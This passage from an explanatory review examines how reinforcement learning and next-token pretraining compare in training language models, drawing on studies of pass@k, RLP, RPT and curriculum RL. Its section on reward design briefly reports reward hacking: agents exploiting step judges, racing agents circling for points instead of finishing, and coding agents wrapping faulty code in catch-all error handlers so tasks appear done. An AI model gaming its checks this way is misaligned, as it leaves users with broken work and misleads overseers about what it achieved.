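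After talking to Sutton, Dwarkesh Patel made a related point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that imitation learning is continuous with RL and complementary to it. The gradients support this, since next-token training on a model's own correct attempts is a form of RL. By 2026 Sutton held a compatible view, that prior knowledge and new learning need not conflict in principle. Javed was happy with any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Both seem less radical on this point than Silver, who plans to use no human data.

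Even when an agent finds rewards, it can be hard to tell which actions led to them. In its simplest form, RL multiplies the gradient for every token of an attempt by the same number. If a model makes three wrong turns in 10,000 tokens and still gets the right answer, RL reinforces the wrong turns too. Over many attempts this should partly average out, because wrong turns are more common in attempts that fail, but it adds a lot of noise. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RL "terrible" partly for this reason, though he thought everything else was much worse. A second model could judge each step separately, but he warned that models learn to exploit such judges.

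Choosing the right reward is also a problem. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, agents controlled boats in a racing game and got points for hitting targets along the course. They learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Rafael Rafailov, a researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, sees a milder version of this problem in coding agents. According to VentureBeat, he complained that they often wrap doubtful code in a construct that catches any error and lets the program continue. The agent completes its task, which is all the reward measures, but the fault remains in the code.

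Rafailov would change what the reward measures. Current training gives a model a hard problem, rewards the solution and discards whatever the model discovered on the way. He would have the model work through a textbook, one chapter and exercise after another, and reward its progress. This might teach a model how to learn, but developers would still have to define progress, and if they measured it as improvement, a model could score well by doing badly on the early exercises.

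Some goals have no usable reward, or one that arrives far too late. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) gives the example of founding a company, where it can take five to ten years to find out whether the early decisions were good.

Pretraining may make a badly chosen reward less dangerous. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that models trained on a huge amount of human writing pick up a rough approximation of human values. The penalty for diverging from the base model then limits how far training on the reward can change them. In the earlier example, with β = 0.2, a behaviour that the starting model shows once in a million attempts could rise to only about 0.015% of attempts, even if the reward mistakenly favoured it. An agent that starts with random parameters has no sensible behaviour for such a penalty to preserve.

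These replies make a strong practical case for starting with prediction wherever good data exist, but they don't show that reward is the wrong objective. "Reward is enough" may still be true in principle, just as the corresponding claim about prediction may be.

### Jerry Tworek's change of mind

Jerry Tworek led the development of o1 and o3, the OpenAI models that made large-scale RL central to the field, and left the company in January 2026. In an interview with the podcast *Core Memory*, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said he had once expected scaled-up RL to lead directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He now thinks AGI also requires continual learning and multimodal perception, but he still expects it by 2029.

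That account of Tworek's earlier view is the reporter's paraphrase. His quoted words, from a different podcast, are narrower and concern what happens when current models fail at a task: "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly." The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* also quotes him as saying that models lack a very good mechanism for updating their knowledge after a failure. Unless they can get themselves unstuck, he said, "I don't think I would call it AGI."

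Tworek's complaint is about models after release, when their parameters no longer change. RL, on which he built his career, lets a model learn from failure by changing its parameters during training. A released model can still notice a mistake and try another approach within the same conversation, but he evidently thought the models of early 2026 did this too poorly.

According to Stellar Moments' summary of the same interview, he still sees practically no limit to how much RL can improve a skill that developers train directly, but he suspects that generalisation to other tasks is "probably not that great". His view resembles Ord's hypothesis about breadth and comes from someone who has seen large RL runs first-hand, but he gave no measurements.

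Tworek therefore still sees a role for RL. In *前OpenAI研究副总裁*, 许 covers a later interview and lists among its main points that large-scale RL is an unavoidable step towards AGI. In that interview, Tworek recalled that Sutskever had told OpenAI's staff in early 2019 to train a huge generative model on all the data they could get, and then train it with RL. Tworek seems to have moved from thinking this plan was enough to thinking it was necessary but incomplete.

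Jerry Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond both pretraining and RL, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Like Sutton, he wants models that learn while people use them. Sutton and Javed think this requires new algorithms, because updating a whole network on one new example damages what it learned earlier. They propose giving each parameter its own learning rate, so that most parameters barely change, and continually adding new, randomly initialised units. Neither change depends on the objective, since a model that keeps learning after release could learn from predictions, rewards or both.

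## Using reward in place of next-token pretraining, or within it

The hope that reward could replace next-token pretraining rests largely on two systems DeepMind built for the board game Go. AlphaGo (2016) first learned from human games and then improved through RL, much as language models do now. AlphaZero (2017) started with random parameters, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo.

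### What AlphaZero can show about language

AlphaZero's success doesn't prove that human games held AlphaGo back, because the two systems also differed in other ways, including network design.

Starting RL from an untrained network is also much easier in Go than in language. When two copies of an untrained network play each other, both move almost at random, but one still wins, so nearly every game gives RL a success and a failure to learn from. An untrained language model, by contrast, almost never earns a reward.

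AlphaZero also benefits from exact rules, which let it work out the position after any move and search through possible continuations before it plays. The network learns to predict the move that the search ranked highest, so it has a target at every turn in addition to the result of the game. We have no comparable rules for predicting how a reader will respond to an essay or how an experiment will turn out.

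### The argument that prediction traps a model

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that language models are stuck where AlphaGo was. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most text is *passive data*, which gives the results of reasoning without the reasoning. For example, "3 × 4 = 12" doesn't show how to multiply.
2. A model can lower its loss on such data by learning surface patterns instead of the method.
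3. Those patterns determine which attempts the model makes in RL, so it rarely tries a better method.
4. RL therefore improves the model only within a poor region, which they call a local minimum.

As an example of the second step, they cite evidence that models asked to write Python with lists indexed from 1 often index them from 0 anyway, as in ordinary Python.

The first two steps are more about the data than the objective. Han and colleagues expect a model to learn multiplication better from text that shows the working, such as "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12", and next-token prediction can use such text too. They prefer RL because this text is scarce and an agent pursuing a reward can generate its own. Their distinctive claim is that later RL cannot undo the damage done by next-token pretraining.

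### The test on a small Go board

Han and colleagues tested this claim with Go on a 9×9 board. One agent learned to predict the moves in 80,824 professional games. Two others started with this kind of imitation and then trained with RL, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. A fourth learned by RL alone. The RL followed AlphaZero's method, and the published schedule has 200 rounds of 102,400 games, or about 20 million games.

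The agent trained by RL alone won 100% of its games against the imitator. It won 66% against the agent with a penalty of 0.1 and 92% against the one with a penalty of 0.5.

The 100% result is unsurprising. If the RL-only agent followed the published schedule, it learned from about 250 times as many games as the imitator. The other results are more relevant, but they seem to reflect the penalty rather than the pretraining. The penalty pulls an agent towards its starting policy however long it trains, and the agent with the larger penalty did worse. Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, an agent that began with human games could reach the same optimal policy as one that didn't.

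They reply that developers generally can't remove the penalty for language models, because the models start to produce gibberish that still gets high rewards. This seems less convincing now. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran RL on mathematics problems without the penalty, using models of up to 20 billion parameters. There is less need for a penalty when a program checks the answers. Even so, real training is limited, and pretraining could still slow RL down in practice.

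### A proxy test with a language model

Han and colleagues could not train a language model from scratch by RL, so they tried a smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The model had to choose which of four vectors was orthogonal to a given one. Two vectors are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero, so [0, 0, 2] is orthogonal to [−2, −1, 0]. The experiment used 100 questions for training and 100 for testing.

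| Additional training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 100% | 80% |

The supervised examples gave only the answers, and the model went through them 100 times. It learned to answer immediately, without working anything out. When RL began, there were no worked attempts to reinforce, which makes this a small, clear example of the trap the argument describes.

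But fine-tuning on bare answers created this trap, and the experiment doesn't test whether pretraining creates one. The Qwen model had already been through next-token pretraining and instruction tuning, and it solved 89% of the test questions before the experiment. The researchers chose the task partly because the model could already produce some correct reasoning, which makes RL much more efficient. The RL-only model therefore built on abilities from earlier training, and it solved only four more questions out of 100.

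### Obscure programming languages

Han and colleagues also gave models from 2024 the rules of two obscure programming languages and asked them to write simple programs. In Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, programs by OpenAI's GPT-4o printed a two-letter word correctly 13% of the time after ten examples and never copied a five-character input. Programs by OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL after pretraining, printed the word 65% of the time and copied the input 95% of the time, but sorted a list of five items correctly only 1% of the time. In Befunge, whose programs run in several directions across a grid, o1 was slightly less reliable than GPT-4o at printing words, and neither model could write a program for factorials.

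These results showed that the models' skill in Python didn't transfer well to unfamiliar rules. But o1's lead in Brainfuck counts against the idea of a trap, because o1 was trained with RL after next-token pretraining. The models are also several generations old, so their scores don't show what models can do in 2026.

### Learning to reason before learning language

Han's group accept that RL from scratch on ordinary language is infeasible because rewards would be too rare. They propose starting with logic games and other synthetic tasks that use very few tokens, then gradually making the tasks harder and the vocabulary larger. Developers could then keep the middle layers of the network, where they expect the reasoning to be, and train new input and output layers for language. A separate memory would hold factual knowledge.

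Han and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to transfer. Pretraining on code before natural language is already common practice, and code is a structured, artificial kind of text. Researchers have also trained only the vectors that represent a transformer's tokens, leaving its internal parameters random, and found that it could do modular arithmetic and match brackets. However, models learn from code mainly by next-token prediction, so the success of code supports starting with structured data more than it supports starting with reward. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting data through interaction is expensive, and that the skills needed for a narrow set of games may not cover those needed for language.

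### Starting RL before pretraining is finished

Two studies from 2026 suggest that RL works better from a late checkpoint than from an early one, meaning a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. This is the opposite of what we would expect if next-token training trapped models more deeply as it went on.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. The first checkpoint to benefit had trained on only 4 billion tokens, about a fifth of what a widely used formula recommends for a model of that size. RL raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, even though RL alone used only final answers and no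 worked solutions.

The early results depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported figures are for runs that did improve. The corpus was also about 20% high-quality mathematics, a much higher share than in ordinary web text.

On harder, competition-style problems, RL from these checkpoints worked less well than supervised fine-tuning. A 4-billion-parameter model started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining helped much more, and RL then matched fine-tuning when scored on one solution per problem. Checkpoints that solved more problems before RL also tended to solve more afterwards. So in these experiments, next-token training on relevant text prepared the model for RL.

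Supervised fine-tuning did more damage than pretraining. It lowered scores on general tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a checkpoint, the model solved more problems both on the first try and within 32 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, RL still improved first-try results but slightly reduced the number of problems solved within 32 tries. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those solutions instead of finding others. This is similar to the vector experiment, and it is evidence against only one particular use of next-token training.

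They also tried using both objectives at once, averaging an RL update and a supervised update at each step. This gave the best results with 32 tries among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, and it preserved general abilities. However, it was less accurate on the first try than either RL or supervised fine-tuning alone.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so their results don't establish when RL is worth the computation it uses. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL. They used chess because they could control the data and check every move. Their models first learned to predict the moves in human games, then learned to write out possible continuations as a chain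 of thought, and were finally trained with RL on puzzles. A model got a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct.

When the total budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because the extra RL did not make up for a weaker starting model. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. A formula fitted to models of several sizes gave an RL share of about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million, each at the budget where that size was the best choice.

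More pretraining also made RL more productive. A checkpoint's loss on human games closely predicted its puzzle score after RL, with a rank correlation between −0.93 and −0.99, depending on the amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games improved more with each tenfold increase in RL computation. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

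This is strong evidence against the idea that more next-token prediction makes a model harder to improve, at least at these sizes. It doesn't rule out that a model with no pretraining would eventually do better, because every run started from a pretrained checkpoint. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but it used self-play and an external search, which these models lacked. How well reward works from scratch therefore depends on the training design as well as the subject. Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone "not yet practical" for reasoning in language models.

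### Rewarding correct predictions

Another approach keeps ordinary text but trains on it with RL. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, or RPT, a model reads part of a document, writes a chain of thought about how it will continue, and then predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. A prediction can also cover several tokens, but all of them must match. Any document can supply RL problems this way, without human labels. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) similarly has the model reason about the next segment of a text, which is longer than a token, and uses the real segment as the correct answer.

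Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They trained a model of 14 billion parameters on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using a small model to identify tokens that were easy to predict and skipping them. For each remaining position in a batch, the larger model generated eight chains of thought.

On the hardest tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8% with this training. Without the training, the model was only 1.4% accurate when it reasoned about the next token. The training also raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.9% to 71.1%. After further RL on problems with checkable answers, the trained model scored 58.3% on a held-out set, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same RL.

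The word "pre-training" is misleading because the starting model had already finished pretraining and then learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. The comparison with next-token training is also weak. When Dong and colleagues continued ordinary next-token prediction on the same mathematics text, the model's score before further RL fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. The training probably disrupted the reasoning the model had learned to do before answering, so the result is a poor estimate of what well-designed next-token training could do.

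RPT's average reward is highest when the model always gives the most common continuation, so RPT, unlike log loss, doesn't teach the model realistic probabilities.

### Rewarding useful thoughts

RLP, a method from Nvidia and several universities, keeps the probabilities. The model writes a chain of thought, here called a thought, before a token in an ordinary document. The reward is the amount by which the thought raises the log-probability of the token that actually comes next:

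reward = log₂ p(token | context, thought) − log₂ p̄(token | context)

Here p is the current model, and p̄ is a slowly updated average of its recent versions, which predicts the next token without using a thought. Suppose a text reads "The train travelled for 3 hours at 60 km/h, so it covered", and the next token is "180". p̄ gives this token a probability of 1/8. If p gives it 1/2 after the thought "60 × 3 = 180", the reward is −1 − (−3) = 2 bits. If p gives it 1/16 after a thought about railway timetables, the reward is −4 − (−3) = −1 bit. Training makes the first thought more likely and the second less likely.

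*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average reward for a thought equals the reduction in log loss it produces. The reward therefore uses the same measure as next-token training, but the updates apply only to the thought's tokens, with no separate next-token loss. Unlike RPT, RLP gives partial credit when a thought makes the correct token more likely but the model still predicts a different one.

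They compared RLP with continued next-token prediction on two models, before and after identical post-training. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Stage | Continued prediction | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Before post-training | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | After post-training | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron Nano, 12 billion | Before post-training | 42.8 | 61.3 |
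| Nemotron Nano, 12 billion | After post-training | 65.3 | 68.1 |

Both models in the 12-billion-parameter comparison started from a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. The ordinary model continued training to 20 trillion tokens, while the RLP model trained on only 250 million more. In a separate test, RLP raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.7% to 65.0%.

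After post-training, the lead over ordinary prediction shrank by about half in the smaller model and from 18.5 points to 2.8 in the larger one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with post-training. Much of the initial gain probably came from a habit of reasoning before answering, which post-training also teaches, but the larger model's remaining lead is still worthwhile.

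RLP requires far more computation per document than ordinary training, so the researchers also ran a comparison with equal computation. The small Qwen3 model scored 43.4% after RLP training on 170 million tokens, compared with 38.0% after ordinary prediction training on 6 billion tokens, about 35 times as many. This is good evidence that computation alone doesn't explain the advantage before post-training. The published comparison after post-training matched the amount of text instead, so it doesn't show how much of the final lead would remain with equal computation. RLP also beat RPT by about 7 points with equal computation.

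The method would take a lot of compute to use on a whole corpus. In the preferred configuration, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, a total of up to 32,768 tokens, to learn from one token of text. The researchers chose one random token per document. Limiting thoughts to 64 tokens reduced the small model's average to 11.5%, so short thoughts were not a workable substitute. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help, which is further evidence that RL on language models can work without one.

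### Next-token loss as a reward

Ordinary next-token training can itself be written as RL with an unusual reward. Suppose the model samples one token after a given context. It gets a reward of 1/p if the token matches the text, where p is the probability it gave to that token, and 0 otherwise. Since it samples the correct token with probability p, the average policy gradient is

p × (1/p) × ∇ log p = ∇ log p

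which is exactly the next-token gradient. If the correct token has a probability of 1%, the model samples it once in 100 attempts, but the reward of 100 makes up for this.

The text shows which token is correct, and the model has already computed its probability, p, so this method doesn't have to wait for the model to sample that token, as ordinary RL does. Developers can therefore change the reward without losing the efficiency of next-token training.

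Wu and colleagues gave the correct token a reward of (1/p) raised to the power (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. With β = 0, the reward is 1/p, and this is ordinary next-token training. For p = 1/4, that reward is 4. It rises to about 4.4 with β = −0.25, so training concentrates more probability on the correct token, and falls to about 3.3 with β = 0.5. In other runs, they gave a small negative reward to wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely choices.

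They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens with these rewards, trained them on another 100 billion tokens of more reasoning-heavy data, and then ran ordinary RL on mathematics. Models with 4 and 10 billion parameters did better with β = −0.25 than with β = 0.5, both on average accuracy and when they had 64 tries. This is surprising because β = 0.5 gives more varied output before RL, and RL needs different attempts to compare. But with β = 0.5, the output quickly lost its variety early in RL and the answers became much shorter. Penalising very unlikely tokens gave the best results in the 10-billion-parameter model. The experiments covered only a few settings and one subject, but they show that the form of the prediction loss can affect how well later RL works.

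### What still separates the two objectives

These methods leave no sharp mathematical line between prediction and RL. The practical differences are who writes the intermediate text and what decides whether an attempt succeeded. In RLP, the model writes its own thoughts, but a person usually wrote the token it has to predict. RLP could help with reasoning that writers leave out, since the model can try several explanations and keep those that make the result easier to predict.

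RLP doesn't free the model from human mistakes, because a thought that leads the model to predict a common error will often earn a reward. So although RLP uses RL, it doesn't answer Sutton's objection that prediction lacks a goal in the world.

A test of reward as a replacement for prediction would have to exclude all human text from training, as Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence plans to do. Until the company has results, its plans are not evidence that the approach works outside games.

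## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

RL on language models almost always starts from a pretrained model. When the RL-trained model solves a problem that the pretrained model got wrong, it may have learned something new, or it may now reliably write a solution that the pretrained model wrote only occasionally. If RL only makes existing solutions likelier, new abilities have to come from pretraining or from worked examples supplied by another source.

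### Making a solution likelier or making it possible

A useful test of whether the base model lacked an ability is whether it would find a solution within a practical number of attempts. Asking only whether it could ever produce one is too weak a test, because a language model gives almost every text a probability above zero, so even a poor model could write a correct proof by luck.

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

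1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 23%, and with 0.01%, to 2.5%.

In practice nobody knows s. Researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how likely a random choice of k of those answers is to include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

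Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four answers is correct, two drawn at random include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 51%.

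With a large k, a model can also get a right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, four random guesses would include the right answer about 94% of the time. Pass@k is also a poor guide to how useful a model is, because it counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which of the 256 answers was correct.

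### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR at values of k up to 1,024. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL versions were trained on school and competition problems and rewarded only for a correct final answer. The base and RL versions got the same prompts, without worked examples.

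With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

The two versions also solved largely the same problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model found at least one correct answer to 23 problems. The RL model did so for 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a published extract from a coding benchmark, the RL model solved 20 problems, 19 of which the model it started from had also solved.

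To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after problems that were easy to guess were removed, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the RL model. The AIME samples are small, but the coding results support them, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

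This is good evidence that RL mostly made existing solutions more likely in these models. The further claim that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve depends on how long the model trains. In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

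| RL updates | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 updates, pass@256 had barely changed, and on MATH500 it was slightly higher than before training. Reinforce++, another RL algorithm in the same comparison, finished about half a point above the base model on all three sets of problems. The clear drop in pass@256 came later, when the model was still improving on its training problems but hardly at all on new ones. This drop looks more like overfitting to the 2,000 training problems than a general property of RL.

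Part of the loss comes from less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8 also raised pass@k a little. Adding a small penalty for departing from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

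Unlike the RL-trained models, a distilled model beat its base model at every value of k. DeepSeek had made it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long chains of thought written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. So the small model could learn more than RL on its own attempts had taught it. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through RL, so some of what the small model learned from it may have come from RL.

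### Twenty-nine grade-school problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong when it chose the most likely token at each step, but got right after RL. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved 23.5% of the problems with one attempt, 60% with four, and all 29 with 64.

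The base model already solved these problems in nearly a quarter of attempts. We therefore can't generalize from this result on easy, familiar material to problems that the base model almost never solves.

Du and colleagues also examined a related model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. RL most strengthened the features for arithmetic operators, line breaks between steps, and the markers around mathematical expressions. When they added these features to the base model without any RL, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL.

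That accuracy counted only answers that were both correct and in the right format. When the researchers ignored format, accuracy changed much less. Most of the early gain therefore came from formatting answers so that the grading program recognised them. With 2,000 further updates, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

Better formatting probably explains some of the gain at k = 1 in the larger comparison as well. Yue and colleagues note that base models often gave badly formatted or meaningless answers when the prompt contained no examples.

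### How reward amplifies a rare method

The parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues shows how RL can make a failing model succeed without teaching it a new method. Only a quarter of the 50-bit training sequences included the intermediate steps, and the rest gave just the answer. After training on next-token prediction alone, the models did no better than chance when they chose the most likely token at each step. RL then raised their accuracy to 100%.

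The models had already learned the worked method, as their accuracy shows when they sampled tokens instead. Let p be the share of worked sequences in the data. A well-trained predictor reproduces that share, so it writes a worked solution with probability p and gets it right. Otherwise it answers immediately. Computing the parity of 50 bits in one step is too hard to learn, so it guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

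p + (1 − p)/2 = (p + 1)/2

With p = 1/4 this is 62.5%, and the models' accuracy matched the formula for every value of p that the researchers tried.

Choosing the most likely token fails because of a decision at the second token. A worked solution begins with the first input bit. An immediate answer is a guess, so it matches that bit half the time. The first token is therefore the first input bit with probability

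p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

This is over one half, so the model always starts this way. It then either continues the worked solution or stops. Given that first token, the probabilities are

continue: p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

stop: 1 − 2p/(1 + p) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The model is more likely to continue than to stop only if 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. With p = 1/4, it stops with probability 0.6, so it gives the first input bit as its answer, which is correct half the time.

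RL raises the share of worked solutions. In its simplest form, the model samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with next-token prediction. With p = 1/4, eight attempts include on average two worked solutions, both correct, and six guesses, three of them correct. Worked solutions therefore make up two of the five correct attempts, or 40%. This is more than one third, so after training on these attempts the model writes out the whole solution when it chooses the most likely token.

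Each round doubles the odds of a worked solution, because it keeps every worked solution but only half the guesses. Even if worked solutions start at 1% of the data, six rounds are enough to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model that uses linear predictors. The growing share of worked solutions also explains why answers get longer during RL, although the reward does not favour length.

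Pass@k would be almost useless here, because the model before RL is right at least once in four attempts about 98% of the time, and guessing would give 94%. A quarter of its attempts contained a complete, correct derivation, which is more informative. The training data contained these derivations from the start, and RL made the model use them every time.

The same researchers found this pattern in multiplication. When a quarter of the training examples for five-digit numbers showed the working, accuracy when the model always picked the most likely token stayed near zero in pretraining and rose quickly under RL. When only 10% of the examples for seven-digit numbers showed the working, the models never learned the worked method in pretraining, and RL then failed in all three runs.

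A pretrained Llama model was fine-tuned on GSM8K with step-by-step working in only 5% of the examples. With RL, it quickly matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with full working in every example. It then kept improving, and its solutions looked different from the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining, so this may not be a new ability.

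### From no successes to all of them

A better test of whether RL can add an ability uses problems that the starting model never solves. A well-known example is ProRL, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that runs RL for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that RL can go beyond a base model on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, which the base model did badly on. The paper adds that such results often come from large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to tell how the model found a new strategy.

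Sun and colleagues based their own experiment on a single family of problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that could not have been in any model's training data, and explained its rules in the prompt. A typical task was to write a program that accepts every tape containing the colours green, green, red, blue, blue in that order.

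The experiment started with an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the model never wrote a program that passed all the tests for a problem. If the problems were equally hard, 12,800 failures would put its success rate below about 0.02%.

Ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere, as expected when every attempt fails. The researchers then trained in two stages:

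1. The model got partial credit, equal to the share of test cases that its program passed. This helped for about 100 updates and then stalled, with hardly any fully correct programs.
2. They switched to a reward for fully correct programs only. For about 450 updates the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it suddenly jumped to nearly 100%.

The trained model solved every test problem. The partial credit seems to have made complete solutions just common enough for RL to find. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would give the model a correct program to learn from in most updates.

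This is the clearest evidence in these studies against the view that RL can't exceed the base model. Calling the solution "possible" before RL because its probability was above zero would make that view impossible to refute. However, the model could already follow the rules of the new language well enough to pass some of the test cases, and the researchers had to find a reward that gave credit for this.

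Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder Manufactoria family, the model passed slightly more test cases but never wrote a complete solution. Practice on related problems could replace partial credit, but only if the problems were similar enough. The model succeeded after training on other pattern-matching tasks, but not after training on equally difficult tasks that treated the colours as binary digits.

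Sun and colleagues also tested how far a newly learned skill transfers. They trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises for features such as gravity, moving containers and several balls. It then solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two of these features, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

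### A few solutions from a teacher

Mathematics problems rarely offer such partial credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used worked solutions from a teacher model instead. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems the model almost never solved. The teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The model trained on those solutions, then did ordinary RL on a wider selection of problems.

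They applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It raised average pass@256 on three sets of mathematics problems by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

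Some of this movement is chance. Cai and colleagues point out that 256 failures in a row only show that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. A problem with a 1% success rate will look unsolvable in one test of 256 attempts and solvable in the next about 7% of the time. But chance alone would move similar numbers of problems in each direction, and 226 moved one way while only 38 moved the other.

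A bigger worry is that some models' starting scores are suspiciously low. One was a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason through distillation, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Perhaps many answers were cut off at the length limit or had the wrong format. If so, part of the gain came from fixing those failures rather than from better mathematics. The researchers do not report checking the reasoning by hand.

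The study also doesn't show whether the new abilities came from RL or from the teacher's solutions, because it reports no results for models trained on those solutions without RL. A few dozen examples per round are far fewer than distillation normally uses, so RL probably played a large part in extending the methods to other problems. The result suggests that small amounts of imitation can introduce methods that RL then amplifies.

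### What pretraining has to supply

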